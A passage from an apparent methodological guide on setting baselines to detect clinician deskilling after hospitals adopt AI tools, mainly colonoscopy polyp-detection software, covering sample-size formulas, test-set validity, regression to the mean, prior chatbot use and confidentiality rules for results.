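These cases can present an emergency that a hospital sees once in five years, without putting patients at risk. They are also the least like real work, at least when they are written, because the writer has already done part of the clinician's job by deciding which facts to mention. The "known" answer may be debatable too, and some formats, such as script-concordance cases, are designed to score clinicians against a panel of experts who don't all agree.

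The table compares the four sources. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Source | Realism | Known answers | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine quality records | High: real patients and ordinary work | Partial: pathology confirms findings, but misses stay unknown | Low where the records exist | Easy to continue, but the patients change |
| Silent running | High: real patients and ordinary work | Only for the cases that experts review | Moderate to high: technical set-up and expert review | Possible whenever the hospital hides the output, but with new cases each time |
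| Test sets | Moderate: real images, but an artificial mix and no consequences | Yes | High to build, low to reuse | High, as long as clinicians don't remember the cases |
| Written or simulated cases | Low on paper, higher in a good simulator | Yes, though experts may dispute them | Moderate on paper, high in a simulator | High with matched versions |

### Do test-set results predict clinical performance?

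Only weakly, as far as anyone can tell, and the evidence comes almost entirely from mammography.

Clinicians behave differently when nothing is at stake. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic and differed less from one another. A test-set score is therefore a poor estimate of how well a clinician does with patients.

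A test set might still rank clinicians in the right order. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues examined this with 83 American radiologists in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice* (2017). They randomised each radiologist to one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of the radiologists later read a fifth set. Some sets had 15 cancers and others 30, and in some the cancers were harder to see.

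On the harder sets with 15 cancers, the correlation with clinical practice was 0.46 for sensitivity, the share of diseased cases a reader catches, and 0.24 for specificity, the share of healthy cases a reader correctly clears. On the sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. A hospital that fills its test set with obvious cancers to save time may therefore measure very little. But the confidence intervals were wide (0.16 to 0.69 for sensitivity on the harder sets), so the advantage of the harder sets is uncertain.

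Earlier studies summarised by Miglioretti and colleagues contradict each other. Rutter and Taplin studied 27 radiologists and found that specificity carried over from the test to the clinic but sensitivity did not. Soh and colleagues studied 20 and found moderate correlations between test and clinic for measures of cancer detection, but none for test-set specificity. Samples this small could easily produce both results by chance.

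The British data are much larger. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation between the cancer detection rate on PERFORMS and the rate in real screening was 0.18, so one accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The claim in Chen and colleagues' 2023 abstract that PERFORMS accurately reflects real-life reading is therefore too strong for individual readers. PERFORMS is better at distinguishing between groups of readers. The 56 readers who had at some point scored far below their colleagues on the test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. In a 2019 abstract in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, Chen, James and colleagues likewise found that readers with high sensitivity in practice had higher test scores, as a group, than those who were low on both sensitivity and specificity.

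The correlation between test-set scores and clinical performance is weak partly because the clinical estimates are noisy. Miglioretti and colleagues estimated each radiologist's clinical sensitivity from an average of 26 cancers. With so few, chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 7 percentage points either way, so even a perfect test would have correlated imperfectly with it.

These studies compare readers with one another, whereas a baseline is used to compare clinicians with their own past performance. A test set that ranks radiologists poorly could still detect that one of them has got worse. This seems plausible, but testing it would require a study in which the same people take a test set twice and researchers check whether the change in score matches a change in their clinical work.

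Until someone does this, it would be unwise to conclude from a test set alone that a clinician has lost skill. Using the test set alongside routine records makes more sense. At a workshop of the National Academies in the United States, one participant, Monsees, suggested using test sets to measure sensitivity, because American readers see too few cancers, and the routine audit to measure specificity, because healthy patients are plentiful. The correlations of 0.46 and 0.24 fit that suggestion reasonably well.

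### What to record besides accuracy

A clinician's overall accuracy can rise even as they miss more disease. Suppose a test set has 20 diseased and 80 healthy cases. At baseline, a clinician correctly identifies 16 of the diseased cases and 64 of the healthy ones, for an accuracy of 80%. A year later, the clinician correctly identifies 13 and 69, which raises accuracy to 82% but increases the number of missed diseased cases from 4 to 7.

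Sensitivity and specificity therefore need separate columns. In the example, sensitivity falls from 80% to 65% and specificity rises from 80% to 86%, as one might expect if a clinician has come to leave borderline cases to the software and flags fewer of them when working without it.

Qenam and colleagues provide some evidence that combined scores lose information. They compared 41 Australian readers' test results with the change in their cancer detection rates in practice, from the two years before their first BREAST set to the two years after. Readers whose detection improved had a median sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 66.5% on the test, compared with 85% and 83% for the others. The area under the curve, which combines sensitivity and specificity, hardly differed between the groups (0.87 and 0.83) and had almost no correlation with the change in detection rates. Part of the improvement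 may be chance, since the readers who improved had started with lower detection rates and may have had two unlucky years. But the two groups did read the test differently, and the combined score didn't distinguish them.

In ordinary screening, nobody can confirm that a healthy result was right until years have passed without a cancer, so programmes use the recall rate to approximate specificity.

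Time is worth recording because clinicians can keep their accuracy by slowing down or lose it by hurrying. In colonoscopy, the obvious measure is withdrawal time. Gastronet includes polyp removal in this time, so an endoscopist who finds more polyps will also appear to inspect more slowly. Comparing only colonoscopies in which the endoscopist removed nothing avoids this problem.

Clinicians should state how confident they are in each answer before learning whether it was right. If they are 90% sure of a group of answers, about 90% of those answers should be correct. Suppose that 88% are correct at baseline and 75% at the recheck, with the clinicians still 90% sure. They have got worse and haven't noticed, as Macnamara and colleagues predict. A baseline without confidence ratings couldn't test that prediction.

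Finally, some misses are much worse than others. When the pilots flew by hand during the arrival, they missed 10% of their altitude assignments, by an average of 700 to 1,000 feet. They missed 16% when they navigated without the computer, but the average error was 4,686 feet. Four pilots had read the instruction to descend and said it aloud, then stayed at the same altitude.

In colonoscopy, severity depends mostly on the kind of lesion. Saridakis and colleagues define advanced adenomas as those at least 10 mm across or with certain abnormal features under the microscope. These and high-risk serrated lesions are the most important growths for screening to catch. Serrated lesions are often flat, pale and covered in mucus, which makes them easy to miss, and the ADR doesn't count them. The hospital should settle its severity categories before it sees any results, because people who know what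 they missed will be tempted to call it minor.

### When a measure changes its meaning

Endoscopists care about the ADR because patients whose endoscopists have a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) suggests that this is probably because the ADR reflects how carefully and completely the endoscopist inspects the bowel. On this view, careful inspection protects the patient, and finding an adenoma is partly a sign of that care.

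CADe can raise the ADR without the endoscopist inspecting the colon any more carefully. It marks small adenomas that are already on the screen but the endoscopist might have overlooked, and the value of finding these extra growths is unclear. If most of the additional adenomas are tiny, an ADR of 36% with the software may not protect patients as well as an ADR of 36% without it. The link between ADR and cancer was found in endoscopists working without the software, and nobody has shown that it holds when they use it.

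The letter also argues that CADe may do harm by drawing endoscopists' attention to trivial lesions. It reanalyses the Japanese study in which half of the endoscopy rooms had CADe. In the rooms without the software, endoscopists found significantly more adenomas of 6–9 mm and of 10 mm or more, and they found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate (P = 0.001).

This is worrying, but distraction isn't a very convincing explanation for the cancers. An invasive cancer is usually among the more conspicuous things in a bowel, and it's hard to believe that marks on tiny polyps would make endoscopists overlook half of the cancers. The low P values do argue against chance, as the letter says, but the study didn't randomise patients, so different kinds of patients may have gone to different rooms. If staff tended to send patients with a known or suspected tumour to the rooms without CADe, the same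 pattern would appear. The letter describes the two groups as well matched, so this explanation is also a guess. Finding out would take a randomised trial that counts advanced lesions.

The ADR remains a reasonable measure for an AI-off baseline, since both the baseline and the recheck record endoscopists working alone. It misleads mainly when a hospital compares an unaided ADR with an aided one and treats the difference as a gain for patients. But even the unaided ADR could rise without endoscopists inspecting more of the bowel, because a year of looking at marks on tiny polyps might make them better at seeing such polyps. A fall is also ambiguous. The 6-point drop in the Polish study would matter much less if the missed adenomas were all 2 mm across.

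An endoscopy unit should record the size and type of every lesion from the start, and report the adenoma detection rate (ADR) alongside the detection rates for polyps of 5 mm or more and for advanced adenomas. If the extra adenomas found with computer-aided detection (CADe) are tiny, the 5 mm rate excludes most of them, but its link to later cancer is less direct because the registry uses it as a substitute for the ADR. The advanced adenoma rate is the most relevant measure, but these lesions are also the least common, and a single endoscopist may take years to find enough of them for a fall in the rate to be meaningful.

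## How many cases a baseline needs

Even the adenoma detection rate (ADR), which counts much commoner lesions than advanced adenomas, is an unreliable guide to one endoscopist's skill over a few months. Suppose an endoscopist's true rate is 28%, meaning the rate they would reach over an endless run of similar patients. In any 100 colonoscopies, the measured rate will be higher or lower than that by luck. This is sampling error. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual formula for its size, where p is the rate and n the number of procedures:

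margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true rate is 28% and the baseline has 100 cases, the margin of error is 8.8 percentage points, so 95% of the time the measured rate will lie between about 19% and 37%.

A comparison of two periods contains the sampling error of both. With 40 colonoscopies before the software and 40 after, roughly what the average endoscopist contributed to the Polish study, the margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 40), or 19.7 points. An endoscopist's detection rate could therefore drop from 28% to 15% by chance, with no change in skill.

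Test sets have the same problem. The clinician who went from 16 of 20 diseased cases to 13 in the earlier example may have lost no skill. Even if no other answers changed, three changes in the same direction are about as likely by chance as three coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in four.

### The sample-size formula

To plan a baseline, a hospital has to decide how large a fall it wants to detect and how sure it wants to be of detecting it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a change when there is none, and aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. For two rates p1 and p2, whose average is p, Hickey and colleagues give a formula for the number of procedures in each period:

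n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.842 to the 80% power. For a fall from 28% to 22%, p is 0.25. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.200 and 0.514, and the square of their sum is 2.94. Dividing by 0.06², or 0.0036, gives 817 colonoscopies before the software and 817 after.

| Fall in ADR | Procedures per period, 80% power | Procedures per period, 90% power | Time per period for one endoscopist doing 40 a month (80% power) |
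|---|---|---|---|
| 28% to 16% | 186 | 249 | 5 months |
| 28% to 22% | 817 | 1,093 | 20 months |
| 28% to 25% | 3,397 | 4,548 | 7 years |

Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

*Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* reports a randomised trial planned this way. The calculated sample size for detecting a rise from 24% to 32% was 501 patients per group, close to the 494 that the formula gives. Allowing for a 20% dropout raised the total across both groups to 1,254. An endoscopy unit should make a similar allowance for colonoscopies it can't use. If one in ten has no pathology result, the unit needs about 908 per period to end up with 817.

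### When the same clinicians appear in both periods

The formula treats every colonoscopy as independent, which isn't true when 20 endoscopists do all of them. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) explains what happens when the same groups of patients, or clusters, appear in two periods. Its clusters are intensive care units, but the reasoning also applies to the patients of one endoscopist.

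Some endoscopists consistently find more adenomas than others. These stable differences largely cancel when a unit compares each endoscopist with their own past. But an endoscopist's detection rate can also change over time, for example after a training course, through fatigue or because they start seeing different patients. These changes don't cancel, and more procedures by the same few people don't remove them.

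Arnup and colleagues multiply the ordinary sample size by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

Here m is the number of procedures per clinician in each period, and ρ and η are the correlations between two patients of the same clinician, in the same period for ρ and in different periods for η. If clinicians never change relative to one another, η equals ρ and the expression drops to 1 − ρ, so clustering doesn't increase the number of cases needed. The more clinicians differ in how they change, the further η falls below ρ, and the expression multiplies that gap by m.

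The next table applies this to the fall from 28% to 22%, assuming that ρ is 0.02 and η is 0.016. These values imply that each endoscopist's true rate moves about 4 points up or down between periods, on top of any change they all share. The figures include the method's correction for small numbers of clusters, but they are approximate because the method was designed for randomised trials in which half the clusters take the two conditions in the opposite order.

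| Endoscopists | Procedures each, per period | Total per period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough | – |
| 6 | About 1,070 | About 6,400 |
| 10 | About 170 | About 1,700 |
| 20 | About 55 | About 1,100 |
| 40 | About 23 | About 920 |

A unit with five endoscopists therefore can't reach 80% power by collecting data for longer, at least under these assumptions. It needs more endoscopists, probably from other hospitals.

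The results are very sensitive to the correlation η. In one published example, lowering η from 0.032 to 0.010 raised the number of intensive care units needed from 27 to 77. Arnup and colleagues, who gave the example, knew of only two publications that reported this correlation, so a hospital would do better to estimate it from its own records, by checking how much its clinicians' rates changed between two earlier years without the tool.

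A mixed-effects model builds this structure into the analysis. It estimates the average change while giving each clinician their own starting level, and it can also let the size of the change differ between clinicians. The second part is easy to leave out, but without it the model assumes that everyone changed equally and, if they didn't, will understate the uncertainty in the average change. With five or six clinicians, even the full model has little information about how much the changes vary.

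The Polish study's main comparison was a simple test on the pooled colonoscopies, although Zhou notes that its regression included a random effect for endoscopist. If its 19 endoscopists also drifted by about 4 points each, the interval around the 6-point fall would widen only slightly, from 1.6–10.5 points to about 1.2–10.8 points.

When the same clinicians take a test set twice, stable differences between them cancel out, so a hospital needs fewer people to detect a change in the group's average. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this design. Suppose clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between their first and second scores is 0.7, and the hospital wants to detect an average fall of 5 points. It needs about 21 clinicians if the same people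 take both tests, or about 63 per sitting if different people do. The hospital loses this advantage if staff turnover means few people sit both tests.

### Clinicians picked for a high baseline

A hospital might choose its best endoscopists to try the software first. Even if the software has no effect on them, their unaided rates will probably be lower at the recheck because of regression to the mean. A very high measured rate usually reflects both skill and good luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat.

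Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives an example from health insurance. Among chronically ill members, the fifth with the highest costs averaged about $20,000 to $27,000 in one year, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next, although no disease management programme was running at the time. The average for the fifth with the lowest costs rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

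The effect in colonoscopy would be smaller but large enough to mislead. *High quality colonoscopy* describes 48 endoscopists who performed a median of 104 procedures each, and half of them had adenoma detection rates between 28.8% and 38.1%. Removing sampling error from that spread leaves a standard deviation of roughly 5 percentage points in their true rates.

Suppose true rates in a unit average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each endoscopist's baseline contains 100 colonoscopies. The variance between endoscopists is 5², or 25, and the variance from sampling error is about 21. So 25 ÷ (25 + 21), or 54%, of an endoscopist's measured distance from the average is likely to be real. The best guess for someone who scored 40% is 30 + 0.54 × 10, or about 35%. On average, their score would drop by nearly 5 points at the recheck even if they had lost no skill. The score of someone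 who started at 20% would rise by the same amount on average, which could hide a real loss.

The 35% is a shrinkage estimate, meaning that the measured rate has been pulled towards the group average, with noisier rates pulled further. Using it as the baseline removes most of the problem on average, though it will be too low for the occasional endoscopist who really does find adenomas in 40% of patients. A longer baseline needs less correction, so with 400 colonoscopies the estimate would be about 38%.

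The simplest remedy is to follow every clinician rather than select some by their baseline results. If a hospital has to pick its best performers, it can choose them on one year's results and take the baseline from another year. It would also help to have a comparison group picked the same way but not given the software, since both groups should regress toward the mean equally.

Plotting each endoscopist's change against their baseline will tend to show that the best endoscopists lost the most skill, even if nobody lost any. Good luck at baseline raises an endoscopist's starting rate and also makes the later change look worse. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* recommends taking several measurements, and using a random-effects model when there are more than two rounds.

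Regression to the mean also complicates the Japanese study, in which the rates of endoscopists who started low did not change in the rooms without computer-aided detection (CADe). If the researchers grouped endoscopists by the same results they used as the starting point, the low starters' rates should have risen by chance alone, so the lack of change could hide a small loss. The high starters' rates should then have fallen by chance, which would make their improvement more impressive.

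### Judging individuals or judging the group

Most hospitals will have enough cases to judge clinicians as a group but not individually. In *Sustained success in endoscopic performance*, a study of Ireland's national quality programme, 323 of 703 endoscopists averaged fewer than 100 colonoscopies a year. At that rate, an endoscopist would need more than eight years to complete the 817 procedures for a baseline. The low-volume endoscopists also found polyps less often (28.9% against 32%), so those a unit might most want to check are the hardest to measure.

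*Correlation between adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators*, a small Romanian study, suggests that a correct adenoma detection rate (ADR) requires at least 300 consecutive colonoscopies per physician. This figure is the authors' opinion. It is reasonable for describing a physician's current performance, because 300 procedures give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But it is too few for detecting change. With 300 procedures before and 300 after, a real fall in ADR from 28% to 22% would reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time.

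Testing everyone separately also produces false alarms. If a unit tests 20 endoscopists at the 5% level and none of them has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant decline.

Group results, by contrast, can hide one clinician's decline. If one endoscopist in 20 drops by 20 points, and all do the same number of procedures, the group's average drops by one point. It therefore makes sense to use routine records to decide whether the tool is eroding skill across the department, and to treat a worrying individual rate as a reason to look more closely, for example with simulated cases or a chart that adds up results procedure by procedure.

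### The smallest change that matters

All these calculations depend on the size of fall that a hospital wants to detect. Hickey and colleagues say that clinicians have to choose it, because a statistician can't know what matters to patients. For the ADR, clinicians can use evidence on cancer risk. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a large study in which each 1-point rise in ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, which is cancer that appears between a colonoscopy and the next one due. If the relationship also holds in reverse, a 3-point fall would mean about 10% more interval cancers and a 6-point fall about 20% more. That assumption is very uncertain, because the study compared different endoscopists, and nobody has shown that risk rises at the same rate when one endoscopist's ADR falls.

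Planning to detect a 6-point loss just because the Polish study found one would be a mistake. Naqvi and colleagues warn that published effects tend to be too large, since small studies are more likely to reach significance when luck has exaggerated the result. If only individual studies are available, they suggest planning from the lower end of the confidence interval. For the Polish study, that is 1.6 points, which would take more than 12,000 colonoscopies in each period to detect. Few units could manage that, and most wouldn't need to if they had decided that only a loss of 3 points or more would change what they do.

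As with the severity categories, a department has to set this limit before it sees the results. Otherwise, if it likes the software, it can measure a 4-point fall and then decide that only a 5-point fall would have been serious.

### When "no significant change" means very little

The Polish study also counted adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. Zhou describes the difference as not significant (P = 0.071), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.01 to a fall of 0.24, more than two-fifths of the starting figure.

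A high P value alone isn't reassuring. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, with a P value of 0.92. But the confidence interval extends to a fall of about 0.03, nearly half the original number. The study had too few advanced adenomas to show that their detection had held steady.

A hospital can conclude that skill has held up only if the confidence interval for the change excludes the smallest loss that matters. This is called a non-inferiority comparison, or an equivalence comparison if the interval must exclude important changes in both directions. The table shows four invented results for a unit with a baseline of 28% that set its limit at a fall of 3 percentage points. The intervals are not adjusted for clustering.

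| Procedures per period | Measured change | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1 point | −9.8 to +7.8 | Inconclusive |
| 6,000 | −1 point | −2.6 to +0.6 | No loss that matters |
| 10,000 | −1.5 points | −2.7 to −0.3 | A fall, but too small to matter |
| 2,000 | −6 points | −8.7 to −3.3 | A loss that matters |

The first two results have the same measured change and neither is statistically significant, but only the second is evidence that skill has been maintained. The third is statistically significant but needs no action under the unit's rule.

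If nothing has changed, a unit needs about 3,500 colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of excluding a 3-point fall, and about 880 for a 6-point fall. Calculating power after the results are in can't make up for a small sample because, as Naqvi and colleagues point out, it adds nothing to the P value. Hickey and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't reach the required number pool data with other centres or choose a more common outcome. Pooling is probably better for a small endoscopy unit, since it also brings in more endoscopists.

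## Collecting the baseline before the tool goes live

Once a hospital has chosen its measures and knows how many cases it needs, it usually gets one chance to collect the baseline data, so most of the preparation has to happen before launch.

### The steps in order

1. Write the protocol: the task, the measures, which cases count, how long collection will last and the smallest loss that would matter. Then try it on a month of old records. This is the time to discover that half the endoscopy reports leave out the quality of the bowel preparation.
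2. List everyone who will have access to the tool, with their grade, years of practice and usual number of cases, and ask what AI they already use. Include people who don't plan to use the tool, because they may be a useful comparison later.
3. Collect the unaided cases. For routine records, a full year is safer than the statistical minimum. On the earlier assumptions, 20 endoscopists who each do 40 colonoscopies a month would have enough cases to detect a 6-point fall after about six weeks, but six weeks in winter may not resemble the six weeks of a later recheck.
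4. Record the case mix and workload as the cases come in. For a colonoscopy, that means the patient's age and sex, the reason for the examination, the bowel preparation, the room and equipment, whether a trainee held the scope, and how many patients were on the list that day.
5. Lock the data. Wait for the last pathology results, apply the exclusion rules and give a dated copy to someone outside the department. Any corrections go in a separate log. If the data stay open, people who like the tool may later find reasons to drop an inconvenient month.
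6. Introduce the tool, and note the software version and the date each clinician first used it.
7. Leave a familiarisation period out of the aided results, because clinicians are still learning when the tool is useful. A month or two is a reasonable guess, and weekly results will show whether performance had settled by then. These weeks still count as exposure when the hospital works out how long each clinician has used AI.
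8. Schedule the AI-off rechecks. This belongs in the protocol before launch, with staff time set aside and a supplier contract that lets the hospital switch the tool off. The rechecks should fall in the same calendar months as the baseline cases they will be compared with.

Someone also needs the authority to delay the launch if the baseline isn't finished. In Xu and colleagues' plan for osteoporosis software, each move to the next phase requires acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, and a procedure for going back. Their plan doesn't include a baseline for clinicians, but a hospital could make a locked baseline one of the criteria for ending the silent phase.

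### The AI that clinicians already use

Many clinicians use AI before their hospital introduces any. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice. The report's summary puts current use at over 80%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered.

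Whether this spoils a baseline depends on the task. In the same survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis, so a baseline for diagnostic reasoning may already reflect AI use. A baseline for polyp detection is still free of AI if the endoscopist only uses a chatbot to draft letters.

The hospital can't rely on its list of licensed software to find out which clinicians already use AI. *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (Royal College of General Practitioners, 2025) found that 28% of British general practitioners (GPs) used AI at work. Of all GPs, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, such as ChatGPT, and another 4% combined these with tools from their practice. So more than half of the users had at least one tool that their employer hadn't supplied. An earlier survey of 1,005 GPs, *General practitioners' adoption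 of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that a quarter used generative AI, and that 27% of those users, or about 7% of the whole sample, asked it to suggest diagnoses.

Seniority is also a poor guide to whether a clinician already uses AI. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey of clinicians who look after inpatients at one US centre, 36 of 54 respondents used AI in their clinical work. The share was 69% among those with up to six years of practice and 61% among the rest. The survey was small enough that it could have missed a real difference, but many of the experienced clinicians used AI.

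The questionnaire should therefore ask each person which tools they use, for which tasks, how often and since when. These questions are worth repeating at every recheck, because use may change. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, surveyed a hospital division at the start and end of a two-month pilot. Early use was more for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks, and later use more for documentation, summaries and research. The surveys were anonymous and fewer than half of those invited answered the second one, so the change may partly reflect who replied.

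Existing AI use can bias a baseline in either direction. If clinicians consult a chatbot during the baseline cases, their scores will be too high, and a later supervised test will appear to show a loss of skill. If months of chatbot use have already weakened their reasoning, the baseline will be too low and will hide part of the damage. A supervised baseline test with no other software available prevents the first problem. If clinicians score much lower on that test than on comparable cases at their desks, they may have been getting help at their desks.

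The second problem is harder to detect. Comparing heavy AI users with non-users gives a hint, but the groups may have differed before the heavy users started using AI. Records from before November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, avoid the problem if they are detailed enough. Otherwise, the hospital can describe its baseline as "without the new tool" and report heavy users separately.

### Extra effort and practice

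Clinicians who know they are being measured may take more care than usual. If endoscopists spend ten minutes inspecting the bowel during the baseline and go back to seven afterwards, the recheck could show a loss of skill that never happened. The recheck could also miss a real loss if clinicians hear that the hospital suspects deskilling and try especially hard.

If endoscopists try harder because they are being measured, detection rates and withdrawal times should jump when the unit announces the baseline, then gradually return to normal. A unit can check for this by comparing the baseline with archived months from before the announcement. The best protection is to use data the department already collects. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, has a dashboard showing the adenoma detection rate (ADR) of each facility and endoscopist, according to MedPath's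 *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*. A baseline taken from that dashboard would hardly change how closely anyone felt watched. Clinicians taking a test set know they are being tested, so the conditions should at least be the same at both sittings.

Clinicians may also remember the cases if they take the same test set twice, and a second set is hard to match for difficulty. The hospital can solve both problems by randomly assigning half the clinicians to take set A at baseline and set B at the recheck, and the other half to take them in the opposite order.

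Let s be the real change in skill, p the gain from being used to the format, and d the number of points by which set B is harder than set A. The average changes in score, apart from chance, are:

A then B: s + p − d

B then A: s + p + d

Averaging the two changes cancels the difference in difficulty and leaves s + p. Suppose skill falls by 3 points, familiarity with the format adds 2 and set B is 4 points harder. Scores fall by 5 points in the group that started with A and rise by 3 in the group that started with B. The average is a fall of 1 point, which understates the 3-point loss of skill because familiarity added 2 points.

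A practice set before the baseline reduces that effect, since clinicians will already know the format. The hospital can also estimate the remaining effect by giving both sets, on the same dates, to clinicians who don't have the tool. If this comparison group's scores rise by 2 points, the best estimate of the loss among the tool's users is 3 points.

### Other changes at the same time

A new group of trainees may start in the same month every year, which is one reason to compare each month with the same month in other years. Policy changes are less predictable. If a screening programme starts inviting younger people, who have fewer adenomas, the ADR will fall even though endoscopists are as skilled as before. The change in patients would show up in records of their ages.

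The effects of other improvement efforts can be harder to separate from a tool's. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a before-and-after study in which cancers diagnosed 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy fell from 0.21% of patients to 0.11% after AI was introduced. Butt, one of the researchers, warned that quality-improvement initiatives and growing awareness of adenoma detection rate benchmarks were changing practice in the same period.

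A comparison group without the tool helps to reveal such trends. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 VA facilities that received computer-aided detection (CADe) with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at the equipped facilities and fell by 0.7 points at the others. If the equipped facilities would otherwise have followed the same trend, the gain from CADe was about 4.9 points. With the same trend, a check for deskilling that had no comparison group would have overstated any loss by 0.7 points.

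New equipment often complicates comparisons with the baseline because hospitals tend to buy several things at once. If sharper endoscopes arrive with the CADe software, endoscopists may find more adenomas even with the software off. An AI-off recheck would then overestimate their skill and could miss a real decline. A sudden change on the installation date, including among endoscopists who haven't used the AI, suggests this has happened. It's better to install the endoscopes first, collect a short second baseline with them and then turn on the software. A new reporting template can cause a similar jump by changing what staff write down, so the unit should keep a dated log of all such changes.

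### BRACE as a worked proposal

The two sets of cases Greengrass proposes, one without AI and one with it, are part of BRACE (Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement), a framework he published in September 2026. BRACE makes the baseline part of clinicians' introduction to a decision-support tool, in the setting where they will use it.

The cases resemble script-concordance tests, which ask how new information changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. For instance, a patient with chest pain after a long flight might have a clot in the lung. The clinician gives an initial judgement and a confidence level, then revises both when a scan comes back negative. More evidence follows, so the record includes how the clinician reached the final answer.

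The AI-supported set includes misleading outputs, correct ones, and some that lack context, such as physical examination findings the system never received. Greengrass wants clinicians to experience for themselves how a fluent answer can go beyond the information it is based on.

Doing the AI-off set first is sensible because the tool can't yet have influenced the clinician's answers. But clinicians then have some practice before they start the AI-supported set, so a better score there could come partly from practice rather than the tool. That matters little for Greengrass's purpose, which is partly to teach. A hospital that also wants to measure the tool's benefit would need a comparison group that does both sets without AI.

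Nobody has tested BRACE as a whole. Its components draw on research into memory, learning and automation, but Greengrass acknowledges that he is extrapolating from it and that several central claims need prospective studies. He also warns that the extra prompts and reviews take time from clinicians who have little to spare. A hospital could try the two sets of cases without the rest of the framework, but it would still have to check that the sets are equally difficult and that the scores are repeatable.

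### Who may see the results

BRACE keeps individual records away from line managers and from appraisal, disciplinary and credentialing systems (credentialing determines what a clinician may do at a hospital). It doesn't score clinicians' competence or rank them. Information can leave the protected record only if a clinician consents to including their de-identified results in group reports or asks for an anonymised expert review of a possible AI error.

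Greengrass's main argument for these rules is that the record is useful only if clinicians are candid. It's meant to capture doubts, half-considered alternatives and changes of mind while the case is still uncertain. Clinicians who expect a manager to read it may leave those things out, and the baseline would then show how they wanted to appear. He also argues that a poor interaction with AI doesn't prove the clinician is incompetent, because the tool, the case or missing information may be responsible. The large sampling errors in individual results are another reason for caution.

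The argument for oversight is that it protects patients from clinicians who often miss disease. A second registry entry on MedPath describes a VA programme that measures ADRs centrally, gives feedback twice a year and compares individual providers with local and national performance. The stated reason is that variation in colonoscopy quality is linked to differences in how many veterans develop and die from bowel cancer. If a baseline suggested that an endoscopist was missing most large polyps, a rule that stopped the hospital from acting would be hard to defend.

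Greengrass would leave concerns about competence to existing clinical governance. If a patient is harmed, the usual investigation goes ahead but can't use the BRACE record as evidence. This is reasonable when mistakes are discovered in other ways, but less convincing for errors like a missed diagnosis, which may not be discovered for years and may leave no incident to investigate.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, though. BRACE deals with diagnostic reasoning and excludes procedural skills, while the VA programme deals with routine results from colonoscopy. A hospital can apply different rules to different records, for example:

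| Record | What the clinician sees | What the department sees | What managers and credentialing bodies see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine detection rates | Their own rate | Individual rates with margins of error | Whatever existing oversight rules allow |
| Test-set answers | Their own answers and scores, after the recheck | Group results | Group results |
| Confidence ratings and notes on reasoning | Their own record | Group results | Nothing |
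| A serious miss in a real patient | The full case | The full case | Whatever the incident process requires |

The difficult case is a very poor test-set score. As a compromise, an independent person could hold the names and offer a retest to anyone who scores below a preset limit. If the second score is also very low, that person could ask the department to review the clinician's real cases, without passing on the test answers. BRACE has no such procedure, and adding one might make clinicians less candid. But a narrow rule that clinicians know about before they take part seems better than a promise of confidentiality that the hospital would break in an emergency.

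Even strict rules may weaken over time. Greengrass worries about function creep, in which an organisation gradually finds new uses for data it collected for another purpose. Keeping names separate from results makes such reuse harder. The hospital should also get legal advice before it promises confidentiality, because a court might be able to demand the records.

Participation is another problem, because the developmental parts of BRACE are voluntary and managers don't learn who declined. Greengrass recognises that volunteers may differ from other clinicians. The problem could be worse at a later recheck, since people who suspect their skills have slipped have the most reason to stay away. If 20 clinicians complete the baseline and 12 return, the hospital should compare those 12 with their own earlier results and report that eight are missing. Routine records covering everyone would help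 show whether the missing eight have changed.

### Starting late

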